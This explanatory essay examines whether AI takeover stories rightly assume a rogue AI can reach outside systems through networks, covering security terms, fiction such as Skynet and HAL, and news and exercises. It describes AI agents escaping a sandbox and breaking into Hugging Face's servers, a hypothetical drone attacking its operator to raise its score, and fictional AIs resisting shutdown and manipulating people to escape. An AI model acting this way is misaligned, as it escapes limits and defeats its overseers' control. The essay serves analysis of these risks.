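# Why stories of AI catastrophe assume the AI can act through computer networks, and whether the assumption holds

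## The premise in four steps, and the terms needed to judge it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems take control of a society from its people, or kill them. Playwrights, novelists and film-makers have told versions of it for about a century, and since the 2010s some researchers, company heads and public figures have discussed it as a real possibility. The accounts differ over what sort of AI would do this and why, but most share the premise that the AI can enter and operate computers, devices and weapons that nobody gave it.

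The premise does not depend on the AI's motive. "Rogue AI" is a common name for an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. A system could do this because it is hostile, because it has a badly chosen goal or because of a programming error. In each case it would need some way to act on the world.

### Why the plot needs it

A program has no body and produces only signals while it runs, such as text on a screen, numbers in a file or messages sent over a wire. Those signals can harm people only if a machine carries them out as commands or a person does what they ask. An AI that is connected to nothing, and whose output nobody reads, therefore cannot harm anyone.

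An AI's reach, meaning the set of systems it can act on beyond the computers it runs on, is therefore important. An AI that works through people still needs reach, at least if those people are strangers. To deceive or bribe an engineer in another city, it needs an email account or a telephone line, and for the bribe it also needs a means of payment. Without reach, it could try to persuade only the few people who already operate or use it.

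Spelled out, the premise makes four claims:

1. The AI has, or gains, a connection from the computers it runs on to the outside.
2. Through that connection it gets into systems that belong to others.
3. Those systems move things in the physical world.
4. People cannot stop it in time.

The last claim depends on speed as well as power. People have to notice that something is wrong, trace it to the AI, agree on a response and carry it out before the harm is done. They are much more likely to manage this if the plan takes months than if it takes minutes.

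The plot in this form fails if any one of the four steps fails, but the number of steps is little guide to its likelihood without knowing how the steps depend on one another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has an even chance of holding. If the steps are independent, all four hold with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16, or about 6 per cent. But they are probably not independent. An AI skilled enough to break into other people's systems at the second step would presumably also be good at hiding from the people who try to stop it at the fourth. In the extreme case, where a single unknown (say, how far the AI's skill exceeds that of the defenders) settles all four steps together, the probability that they all hold is 1/2.

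### Where a large model runs, and how it acts

When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the phone does little more than send the text and display the reply. The model runs in a data centre, a building full of computers with specialised chips, which may well be in another country. Small models can run on phones and laptops, but the most capable ones don't, and the takeover stories describe a very capable AI.

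A trained model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output is useful. To run the model, chips combine the user's input with the weights through many multiplications and additions to produce the next small piece of the answer. The weights are stored in a file like any other data, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Some companies therefore guard their weights closely, while others publish theirs for anyone to download.

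A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. A pocket-sized portable drive can hold that much, and a connection that carries one gigabit per second can transfer it in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. Running the model is harder, because the chips must hold the weights in fast memory while they work. A phone has roughly a hundredth of the memory required, and even a single data-centre chip generally has too little, so operators spread a model of this size over several chips. An AI that copied its own weights to a stranger's computer would therefore achieve little unless that computer, or a group of such computers, could also run the copy.

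By itself, a model only turns input into output, usually text. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run programs, send messages or use websites over many steps. The model produces text requesting an action, such as opening a web page. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

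So the software around the model accesses the web page, and the model never does so directly. The machine that software runs on, its network connection and its permissions determine what the agent can reach at the outset. The first two steps of the premise concern whether an agent can later get beyond the reach that its developers and users meant it to have.

### A water utility and its barriers

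The terms needed to judge this premise come from computer security, and most are easier to follow with an example. The example here is an imaginary water utility that serves a medium-sized town. It has an office network with email, billing records and the staff's laptops. At the edge of the town, its pump fills a storage tank. A small, rugged computer next to the pump, called the pump controller, switches the pump on and off.

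The controller is part of an *industrial control system*, the computers that operate physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and centrifuges. The Office of Water (2025) at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, says such systems are meant to make daily operations more efficient and autonomous, with minimal input from human workers. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how they work in a loop. A sensor measures something, here the water level in the tank. The controller compares the measurement with a set point, the level the operators want, and sends a command to an actuator, the part that does the physical work, which here is the pump's motor. The sensor then measures the new level, and the loop repeats. Operators watch this on a screen and can change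 the set point from there. In larger systems, a central server requests data from each remote site at fixed intervals, such as every five or sixty seconds, and can also send out new set points.

The third step of the premise depends on this arrangement, because anyone who can change the set point can run the pump. An operator can also enter the wrong set point by accident, and NIST gives the example of typing 100 instead of 10. EPA (2024) warns that deliberate manipulation of a water system's control equipment could disrupt the production of clean and safe water. Operational technology, the wider class of equipment that also includes building controls and electronic door locks, exists in all sixteen sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure, among them energy, dams, transport and health care.

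To reach the set point, an intruder needs either a credential or a vulnerability. A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves identity to a system. The utility's billing clerk has one for the billing records, and the pump operator has another for the control screen. One definition of *credential* in NIST's online glossary covers services and devices as well as people, so an AI agent can have its own. If somebody steals the operator's password, the control system will accept it from the thief unless the system also requires further proof.

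A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they were not authorised to do. At the utility, it might be a programming error in the email server or a controller still using its factory password. NIST also counts weaknesses in an organisation's procedures, such as a habit of leaving former employees' accounts open. A supplier can issue one fix for a software error to all its customers, though each must install it, but only the utility can change its own procedures.

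*Least privilege* is the rule that each user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Under this rule, the billing clerk's account cannot open the pump screen, even when a thief is using it with a stolen password. NIST's *least privilege* entry also covers processes that act on behalf of users. An AI agent that answers customers' emails under the clerk's account is such a process, so the rule would let it read customer records and send replies, and nothing else. The rule limits what an intruder gains from any one account, but the intruder can still look for another.

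*Segmentation* means dividing a network into parts and controlling what passes between them. For the utility, the most important division is between the office network and the pump controller. EPA's *Network Segmentation* (2024) advises utilities to place a firewall there, a device that filters traffic, and to set it to refuse all connections from the office side except those expressly allowed. The agency also recommends dividing the control network itself, for example by pumping station, so that a problem at one station does not spread to the others. *Layering Network Security Through Segmentation* (2022), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), compares a segmented network with an undivided one, where a single layer of security stands between the internet and the controls.

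An *air gap* goes further than segmentation, because the system has no network connection, wired or wireless, to other networks. The US government's glossary for national security systems, CNSS (2015), specifies that data may still cross an air gap, but only by hand, under human control. If the utility's pump controller had no connection to the office, for example, an engineer might still occasionally update its software from a memory stick. Some suppliers use the term more loosely. *What is an air gap?*, written by Flinders and Smalley for IBM, describes a "logical" air gap as software partitions on networks that remain interconnected. This is segmentation, so a claim that a system "has an air gap" is hard to judge without knowing which kind its owner means.

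The imaginary utility has segmentation but no air gap, which is probably the more realistic choice. According to EPA, organisations typically used to keep their control systems apart from their office computers, then found that they could save money and work more efficiently by connecting the two and sharing data.

A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program under test from reaching other systems, whereas the barriers described so far keep intruders out of the pump controls. The utility's engineer might open a supplier's update in a sandbox before installing it on those controls, and AI developers use sandboxes to test agents whose behaviour they cannot yet predict. NIST's *Sandbox* entry allows the program access to whatever resources its testers authorise. A sandbox may therefore have a permitted connection to the outside, and its strength then depends a good deal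 on how carefully someone set up that connection.

The last term is *kill switch*, which here means any prearranged way to stop an AI system quickly. Few are literal switches. The utility could revoke the credentials of the agent that answers its email, and the company that runs the agent's model could shut down the software around the model or, as a last resort, cut power to the computers.

With these terms, we can restate the four steps for the town. An AI agent in a distant data centre is connected to the internet. It uses a credential or a vulnerability to enter the utility's office network, and gets from there to the pump controller. It changes the set point, and the pump stops. The tank runs dry before anyone notices and restarts the pump.

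Human attackers already attempt the middle part of this. In April 2026, the EPA, the FBI and two other US agencies warned that attackers linked to Iran were exploiting, and in some cases disrupting, control equipment at American drinking water and wastewater systems (EPA, 2026). CISA has urged water utilities to disconnect their controllers from the internet, which implies that some are connected. These warnings show that outsiders can reach such equipment through a network. But they concern human attackers, so they don't show whether an AI could do the same without a person directing it.

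The second step of the premise is ambiguous about how much access an AI could get. On the weak reading, an AI could get into some systems that nobody gave it access to. On the strong reading, it could get into enough systems, or the particular ones that matter most, to overpower everyone who opposed it. A catastrophe on the scale of the stories requires the strong reading. Evidence of a single break-in, however alarming, directly supports only the weak reading, and the strong one needs further argument.

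### Three views of the premise

There are three main views on the premise. The first is that a capable enough AI would get into the systems it needed on its own. The second is that it wouldn't have to, because people will give it access. The third is that real systems are too separate and too well guarded for an AI to gain the reach it has in the stories. A person can consistently hold different views about different systems.

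## How stories and news reports give a rogue AI its reach

Fiction is where most people first meet the idea that an AI can act through computer networks. Writers have to deal with an AI's reach even if it doesn't interest them, because sooner or later a character suggests switching the machine off, and something has to prevent that for the story to continue. The reason the machine can't be switched off depends mainly on how it got its reach. In some stories people give it that reach. In others the machine arises from a network that already goes everywhere, spreads from one computer to the next, or persuades somebody to let it out.

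### Machines that people put in charge

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film of D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), is the clearest case of people handing control to a machine. Dr Charles Forbin designs a computer to control the nuclear missiles of the United States and its allies. His team seals it inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor and a belt of lethal radiation to stop enemies from interfering with it, but these defences also prevent its owners from doing so.

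Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree because each is curious about the other's machine. When the computers begin to exchange material that no human can follow, the leaders cut the link, which is the closest anyone comes to shutting the machines down. Each computer then fires a missile at the other country. The leaders quickly restore the link, and Colossus intercepts one missile, but the other destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town.

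Colossus then extends its reach by giving orders. It has Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer and has guards watch Forbin around the clock. When programmers try to overload it with a doctored test program, it has them executed. When technicians secretly replace the missiles' triggers with fakes, it detonates two missiles and kills thousands.

Forbin's employers therefore supply the connection, the access and the weapons, which are the first three steps of the premise. They also supply most of the fourth by building a computer that nobody can turn off. The film never explains how Colossus learned of Guardian before the CIA did (Forbin can only suggest that he built it better than he thought), or how it detected the fake triggers. These gaps hardly affect the plot, because Colossus already controls the missiles and does not need to break into anything.

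Skynet, the best-known rogue AI in film, starts the same way. In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future describes defence computers "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that the military had removed human decisions from strategic defence. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down. It launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies at home. Neither film explains why the operators could not cut the power or the launch circuits first.

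### Machines that arise from the network

In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", from the mid-1960s, a machine mind arises by accident from the world's telephone network. The night after new satellites join the national exchanges into one system, every telephone in the world rings at the same moment. Over lunch, a group of telephone engineers discuss why. One compares the switches in an exchange to the nerve cells in a brain, and suggests that the combined network now has enough connections for a mind to appear, and that the ringing was its birth cry. As they talk, other systems that depend on the lines begin to go wrong. Someone proposes shutting down the satellites, but it is already too late.

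A machine of this kind doesn't need to escape onto the network, because it is made of the network. But Clarke's engineers take for granted that a network can command whatever it connects, and Clarke doesn't explain how carrying a message would give the machine authority over the equipment that receives it. A telephone line can carry a bank's instructions without holding the bank's credentials. The machine could in principle alter an instruction on the way, but it would have to know what a valid one looked like and get it past any checks the bank made.

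The same idea circulated as a joke among computer staff in the 1980s, according to Cyprus Mail's *The dividing line between fact and fiction* (2025). Engineers keep asking a supercomputer whether there is a god, and it replies that it lacks capacity, then information, then connectivity. When they finally link every computer in the world and ask again, it answers, "There is one now." The joke seems to descend from "Answer", a story of about a page that Fredric Brown published in 1954. In Brown's version, a man then leaps to disconnect the machine, but an unexplained bolt of lightning from a clear sky kills him and fuses the switch shut.

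### Machines that spread

Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) describes the process in more detail, and much of it resembles the later history of computer viruses. Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo, writes a program that follows telephone links from one mainframe to another, breaks in and installs a copy of itself with everything it has learned. He gives it two aims, to acquire memory and to avoid detection. When it starts to work, he gets scared and sends a second program to kill it. The first program stops answering him, and he concludes that it is dead.

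Three years later P-1 contacts Burgess at work. It has learned English and occupies about 20,000 computers, nearly every one in the United States. The attempt to stop it failed because Burgess had already taught it to hide, and when it went silent, he could not tell whether it was hiding or had been destroyed. Ryan does limit its reach, though. P-1 wants a military installation that has its own power supply, but security there keeps it out, and it decides that it needs a human's help to get in.

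Ryan doesn't really explain how a mind spread over thousands of machines, connected by 1970s telephone lines, could think as one. Its size was less of a problem for him than it would be for a novelist now. In the book, all those mainframes together have less than six gigabytes of memory, and the trillion-weight model described earlier would need well over a hundred times as much.

*Terminator 3* (2003) changes Skynet into a machine of this type. A virus disrupts civilian networks and then military ones, and the generals press Robert Brewster, the officer in charge of Skynet, to connect it so that it can remove the virus. He does, but Skynet is itself the virus, and it takes over the armed forces' machines. The heroes fly to a mountain bunker to blow up Skynet's central computer, but find an old fallout shelter instead. In a closing narration, the hero explains that Skynet is software running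 on millions of ordinary computers in offices and student rooms, with no core to shut down.

Even here, Skynet had to trick a general into giving it the missiles, since spreading through the internet gave it a great many computers but no weapons. The film also leaves out how Skynet could keep running after launching a nuclear war against the cities whose offices, student rooms and power stations it depends on.

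The Entity, the AI in the last two *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), starts as a cyberweapon aboard a Russian submarine. It sinks the submarine by deceiving the crew with a false sonar contact, then infiltrates the world's banks, intelligence agencies and armed forces. One American agency responds by having a roomful of typists copy its files on to paper. At first hardly any government wants to switch the Entity off, because each hopes to own it. By the second film it is taking over nuclear arsenals one country at a time.

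The Entity's weakness is that it has to run somewhere, so it needs a data store in a South African bunker that can survive the war it is about to start. The heroes let it into the bunker, mislead it with a modified piece of its original code, and trap it on a single drive. The audience hears each time the Entity takes over another nuclear arsenal, but the scriptwriters say very little about how it got into the launch systems of nine or so countries, which all use different equipment and have every reason to isolate those systems.

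### A machine that persuades someone

Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) has almost no hacking, and its AI, a humanlike robot called Ava, never enters a distant computer. Nathan, the head of a search company, keeps her in locked rooms at his remote house. He invites a young employee, Caleb, to spend a week judging whether she has a mind. Ava can cause brief power cuts through the plates that charge her. During the cuts, which disable Nathan's cameras, she tells Caleb that Nathan is lying to him.

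Nathan mentions that he will soon wipe Ava's memory and build the next model, and this plan to switch her off makes Caleb decide to help her. Caleb gets Nathan drunk, takes his key card and changes the security program so that the doors open in a power cut instead of locking. Nathan later reveals that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape. Nathan believes he has discovered the escape plan in time, but Caleb changed the program the night before. Ava and another robot kill Nathan, and Ava leaves Caleb locked inside and departs in the helicopter sent for him.

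Ava gains access to only one man, one key card and one set of doors, far less than Skynet. Garland doesn't explain how she will recharge away from Nathan's plates, or what she told the pilot. But each step up to her departure requires only things that Caleb could do, so her escape is easier to believe than the takeover of nine nuclear arsenals. The film is also about a single AI with her own body, and it ends before she tries to gain power over anyone else.

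### Where disconnection works

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), controls nearly everything aboard a spacecraft bound for Jupiter but nothing beyond the ship and its pods. When the astronauts Bowman and Poole suspect that it has made an error, they shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It uses a pod to kill Poole outside the ship, turns off the life support of three hibernating colleagues and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman enters through an emergency airlock that he can work by hand, goes to the room that holds HAL's memory, and removes the modules that run its higher functions one by one while it pleads with him.

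HAL has the skill and motive of a machine like Skynet, and differs mainly in that it can't spread beyond its ship. It still kills four of the five people on board. Limits on reach cap the number of people a machine can harm, but they don't make it harmless. In HAL's case, they also left one of the ship's doors outside its control.

In the 2003 miniseries *Battlestar Galactica*, the Cylons, robots that humans built and later fought, attack the whole of human civilisation after forty years of peace. They disable the human fleet through a navigation program installed on nearly every modern warship. Gaius Baltar, the scientist responsible for the program, had given access to the defence computers to his lover, who was a Cylon. The *Galactica* is an old ship about to become a museum, and its commander, William Adama, remembers the earlier war and forbids networked computers aboard. The ship's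 newer fighters carry the program and lose power in their first engagement, so the crew then fights with obsolete fighters from the museum display.

The isolated ship survives, but its society is destroyed, leaving about 50,000 people out of billions. Adama's rule protects the ship only while the crew can manage without networked computers. In a 2005 episode, "Scattered", they link the ship's computers for a few minutes to make an urgent calculation, with barriers against intrusion. The Cylons break through most of the barriers and leave behind code that causes trouble several episodes later.

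### What the premise does for a plot

Writers prefer an AI with wide reach, like Skynet, to one confined to a ship, like HAL, partly because it is harder to switch off. In *2001*, Bowman needs only a few minutes to disconnect HAL once he is back inside. An off switch that easy to reach would end the story too soon for an audience that expects two hours of danger, or six films of it. Giving the AI access to the internet removes that easy ending. It also lets one villain control many machines, so a writer can stage a car chase, a bank failure and a missile launch without adding characters. Wide reach makes ordinary objects frightening too. Driverless police cars hunt the heroes in *Terminator 3*, and the Entity imitates a friend's voice in Ethan Hunt's earpiece, sending him the wrong way through Venice while another friend is dying.

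The same writers usually need a way to end the story, so they restore the single weak point they had removed. The Entity's original code, for example, is in a sunken submarine. *Terminator 3* plays on this convention, as its heroes go after a central computer that does not exist.

This is a reason to distrust the feeling that a real AI would have such reach, though it doesn't show whether one would. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the problem "good-story bias". He argued that people get much of what they hear about the future from films and novels, so the scenarios that make good stories become familiar, and familiar scenarios seem likely. He asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly dies out, without warning and without a successor. He thought such an event might be much more probable than an invasion that human heroes repel,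 but it would not be much fun to watch. He advised raising one's confidence somewhat in the boring hypotheses and lowering it in the dramatic ones.

Applied to reach, this correction counts against a single AI that seizes every device on Earth in an afternoon, but it is less clear what it supports. A company that grants an AI agent broad permissions because nobody read the settings makes a boring story, and so does an agent that tries a password, fails and gets no further. Bostrom's argument could therefore be used to support either the view that people will hand over access or the view that real barriers hold. He thought the correction might raise the total risk of human extinction, since there may be many dull ways to die out that no film has shown. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball describes AI doom as a story that the AI industry imposes on the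 public. That may also be a reason to check a claim more carefully, but a claim's origin can't make it false.

Fiction has also pointed to real risks, and *WarGames* (1983) is one of the best examples involving reach. In the film, a teenager dials telephone numbers at random, finds a military computer that answers, and nearly starts a nuclear war. When someone proposes unplugging the computer, an official objects that losing contact with it would cause the machines in the missile silos to launch, as if headquarters had been destroyed. Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar, that President Reagan watched the film and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a break-in could happen. Vessey replied a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government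 computers.

According to Kaplan, the scriptwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer security expert, who told them that officers sometimes left a connection open so that they could work from home. The film was right about the telephone line because its writers had asked an expert, but that was only part of the plot. Reagan's directive didn't confirm that a computer would want to play at war, and the intruder in the film is a boy with a modem, not an AI. A story can point to a possible risk, but someone like Vessey still has to check whether it is real. The same applies to the scenarios that some AI researchers write to make their case, such as the story of an AI called Sable, which is discussed with the arguments for the first view.

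### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026, Associated Press) reported "Skynet Day" as a new shorthand for 22 July. The date marks the reaction to the break-in. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

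Kellman and Bahr say that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", but they still compare the incident with the alien queen who works a lift in *Aliens*, the dinosaurs that open a door in *Jurassic Park* and HAL reading lips. They write that the question has always been what happens if an AI breaks out. That describes the agents at OpenAI reasonably well, but Skynet never breaks out in the films that Cameron directed, because the military has already put it in command.

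The article also describes Lavender and Gospel, AI tools that the Israeli military uses to suggest people and places as targets. An intelligence officer told the agency that Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The military says its analysts check the suggestions independently. One Reddit user wrote, "Skynet is Here". The name Skynet had therefore come to cover both a system that took access nobody had given it and one whose operators use it as intended. A better sandbox would help only with the first danger.

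The word "rogue" caused a similar dispute. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) that the agents had done what they were trained to do, inside sandboxes with very lax security. He was objecting to the idea of a machine with its own agenda, but the definition of "rogue" used here doesn't require one.

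### Catastrophe by the hour

That autumn several newspapers described how AI might destroy humanity. Vesti.bg's *Четири сценария, по които ИИ може да ни унищожи* (2026), a Bulgarian account of a *New York Post* article, has four scenarios. In one, AI gets past the defences of almost any device, then bursts water pipes, blacks out whole regions and disables phone masts and petrol stations. Getting past those defences is the entire second step of the premise, and the article gives it half a sentence. Patri Friedman, an investor and one of the article's sources, does suggest a route that would not need a network, in which an AI hires or blackmails someone to carry an infected memory stick into a building. Origo's *Áram nélkül, éhezve, káoszban* (2026), a Hungarian article with six scenarios, begins one of them with a "Skynet-like" AI that has already taken control of automated laboratories.

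The most detailed timetable appeared in Britain's *Daily Mail* in November, and foreign sites quickly retold it. According to a Greek version, Newsbomb's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Guy Adams put it together by talking to experts and asking several AI platforms to describe what might happen minute by minute. Chatbots learn from text that includes fiction, so their answers are not independent evidence that the fiction is plausible.

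Adams's story begins in a data centre on the American east coast, where a faulty software update starts to disrupt the servers. The AI system that manages the building has to protect customers' data and keep their services running. It writes a repair and locks out the human engineers because they might slow it down. The update also reaches the identical AI systems that manage the company's data centres in dozens of countries, and they do the same. The systems exchange information constantly, as their original instructions require, and notice that keeping the engineers out is using up valuable computing power. They decide to treat people as enemies. By then the first patient has been harmed at a New York hospital that lost its records system, where doctors saw too late that a young woman had sepsis.

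Up to this point the AI has not broken into anything, because its employer gave it the data centres. The scenario is therefore closer to *Colossus* than to *Terminator 3*. Then the systems begin to persuade AIs that run other networks to join them. Markets, banks, mobile phones and electricity fail in turn, and nuclear weapons come last. Adams does not explain how an AI that manages data centres would persuade a rival's AI, or why the rival's AI would have permission to act on the request. Later the authorities find that there is no single switch, and that stopping the AI would mean hacking into a series of highly secure networks, although the security of those networks had not stopped the AI.

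Newsbomb also mentions two real failures from the article. A fault in a Microsoft update on 12 November disrupted email, and an Amazon outage in October 2025 took some British banks and social networks offline for fifteen hours. These failures are good evidence that many organisations depend on a few suppliers, but since the suppliers' own software went wrong in both cases, they are not evidence about an AI's reach.

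News reports have also altered the expert warnings that introduced the timetable. HeadTopics' *Experts Warn AI Apocalypse Risk Is Exceptionally High Within Three Years*, an English summary, attributes its headline to Paul Christiano, "an executive on the board of OpenAI", and describes a takeover as imminent. Christiano, a researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the lectures in Toronto that month, and the transcript appears in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He did say that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the risk remained "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. But by takeover he meant AI systems directing events on Earth as humans now do. He thought that many people might well die, and treated the loss of human control as terrible even if they did not. He also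 said that no model exists for calculating the risk, and that any number is subjective opinion. His "coin flip" applied only if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He spoke for himself, not for OpenAI. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 per cent over three years.

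HeadTopics also reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that the technology had the potential to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. The warning comes from his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Tom's Guide quotes at length in *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. Amodei imagined a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable, and worried that such a swarm could do this in six to twelve months. His warning is alarming, but it is a conditional fear about a future system, and it doesn't explain how the takeover would work.

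Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a third estimate: a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes his post correctly, but mistakenly introduces it as a 10 per cent chance by the end of the decade, from a man who had left Anthropic. Jacob Coxon was the one who had left, and he gave the end of the decade as his date. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report, describes Hubinger as still leading a team at Anthropic in November. It also quotes Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, who sees serious risks in AI but no credible route to human extinction in the near term.

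Other journalists did ask whether the internet could fall in this way. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, found experts who doubted it was feasible. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Misra said that the internet is a mass of separate networks with varied equipment, and that "there is no central switch to flip". In *Terminator 3*, by contrast, the heroes cannot stop Skynet because it has no centre. Both can be right, because an attacker has to take over a system with no centre piece by piece, and so does anyone trying to take it back.

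By November some people were ready to blame an AI for any large failure. After disruptions at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that a contact in the technology business suspected "SI", or superintelligence. Mullin himself was 98 per cent certain the incidents were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports more ordinary explanations for three: a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft.

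### The drone that never flew

An earlier story was even mistaken for an experiment. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was responsible for AI testing in the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated drone with orders to find and destroy missile sites. It earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator had to approve each strike. The operator's refusals kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers penalized it for that, it instead destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

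News outlets around the world repeated this as something the Air Force had done. The Air Force denied it, and in early June the society added a correction to its summary. Hamilton said he had misspoken, that the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

Hamilton may be right about the motive. Systems trained to maximise a score do sometimes find ways of doing so that their designers never wanted. But his story also depends on an odd arrangement of the weapons. The operator's refusal stops the drone from firing at a missile site, yet nothing stops it from firing at the operator or the tower, though nobody had approved either as a target. If the weapon could not fire without permission, the drone could not shoot the operator, whatever its motive. In Hamilton's version,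 permission affects the drone's score but not what it can do. Listeners focused on the drone's reasoning could easily miss that somebody had given it a weapon it could fire without permission.

### An exercise that begins after the escape

Officials have also acted out this premise in exercises. RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises in which players act as senior members of the US National Security Council during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each run lasted about two hours. About fifty people took part in total, including seven current or former senior government principals, as well as other officials and policy analysts.

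In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water systems and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through the same kinds of equipment worldwide, and have begun to take over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. The players are not told how the agents escaped or how they got into so many different machines. Under the rules, players assume that, apart from the events of the scenario, security weaknesses are much as they are today.

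In the first turn, the players cared most about who was responsible, because China and a rogue AI would require incompatible responses. An attack by China would be an act of war and might require a show of force near Taiwan, whereas a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Some measures seemed sensible in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

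In all four runs the players wanted to shut down the affected machines. They doubted that the government knew which ones to shut down or had the means to do so, and some suggested physical switches built into the equipment. By the second turn they were looking for ways to attack the agents, from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the telephone networks they would need to coordinate a response were probably lost too. In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, they disagreed over whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

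Many players concluded that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively if a rogue AI was behind the attack. Smith and colleagues attribute this to how far the agents had spread in the scenario, which the scriptwriters had chosen. RAND's choice was reasonable, because a test of emergency plans has to begin with an emergency. Smith and colleagues also write that it is unclear how a loss of control would come about, and they do not offer the exercise as an estimate of its likelihood.

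Robot Insurgency cannot help anyone estimate how likely agents are to spread worldwide, because its script assumes that they do. The probability that agents spread and people then fail to stop them is the probability that they spread, times the probability that people fail *given that* they have spread. Suppose the players' pessimism justifies a figure of 0.9 for the latter. The product is then 0.0009 if the chance of a spread is one in a thousand, and 0.45 if it is one in two.

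The players' remarks about what the US government can do now are better evidence, because some players had held senior posts in the departments concerned. Their view that the government could not shut down selected machines at short notice is informed but untested opinion about the fourth step of the premise, and it is not evidence about the first two.

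## The case that a capable enough AI would find its own way in

Nick Bostrom set out the first view at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass people at almost every kind of thinking, which he calls superintelligences. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for it more bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about such machines for about two decades, and Soares is its president. All three think a superintelligence would not depend on anyone's permission and would break into the systems it needed much as human intruders do, but far more skillfully.

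*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter by Bostrom, lists the six abilities he thinks would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. The AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and social manipulation to win people's support. Either might also free it from its developers. The other four are improving its own intelligence, planning, inventing technology and making money. Bostrom calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. An AI with the hacking superpower could by definition out-hack everyone else, so the dispute is over whether any AI will have it.

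### What the view assumes

The argument depends on software containing many flaws that nobody has found. Recent patches are good evidence that it does. Microsoft fixed a record 570 vulnerabilities in one month of 2026 and about 620 the next, according to Schneier on Security, the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier. He credits AI tools that search for flaws, and sees the numbers as a case of AI helping defenders more than attackers. The numbers also suggest how many flaws were in software that customers were already using, but not how many remain. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier treats the number of flaws, and how easily AIs can find the obscure ones, as open questions that will determine the balance between attackers and defenders.

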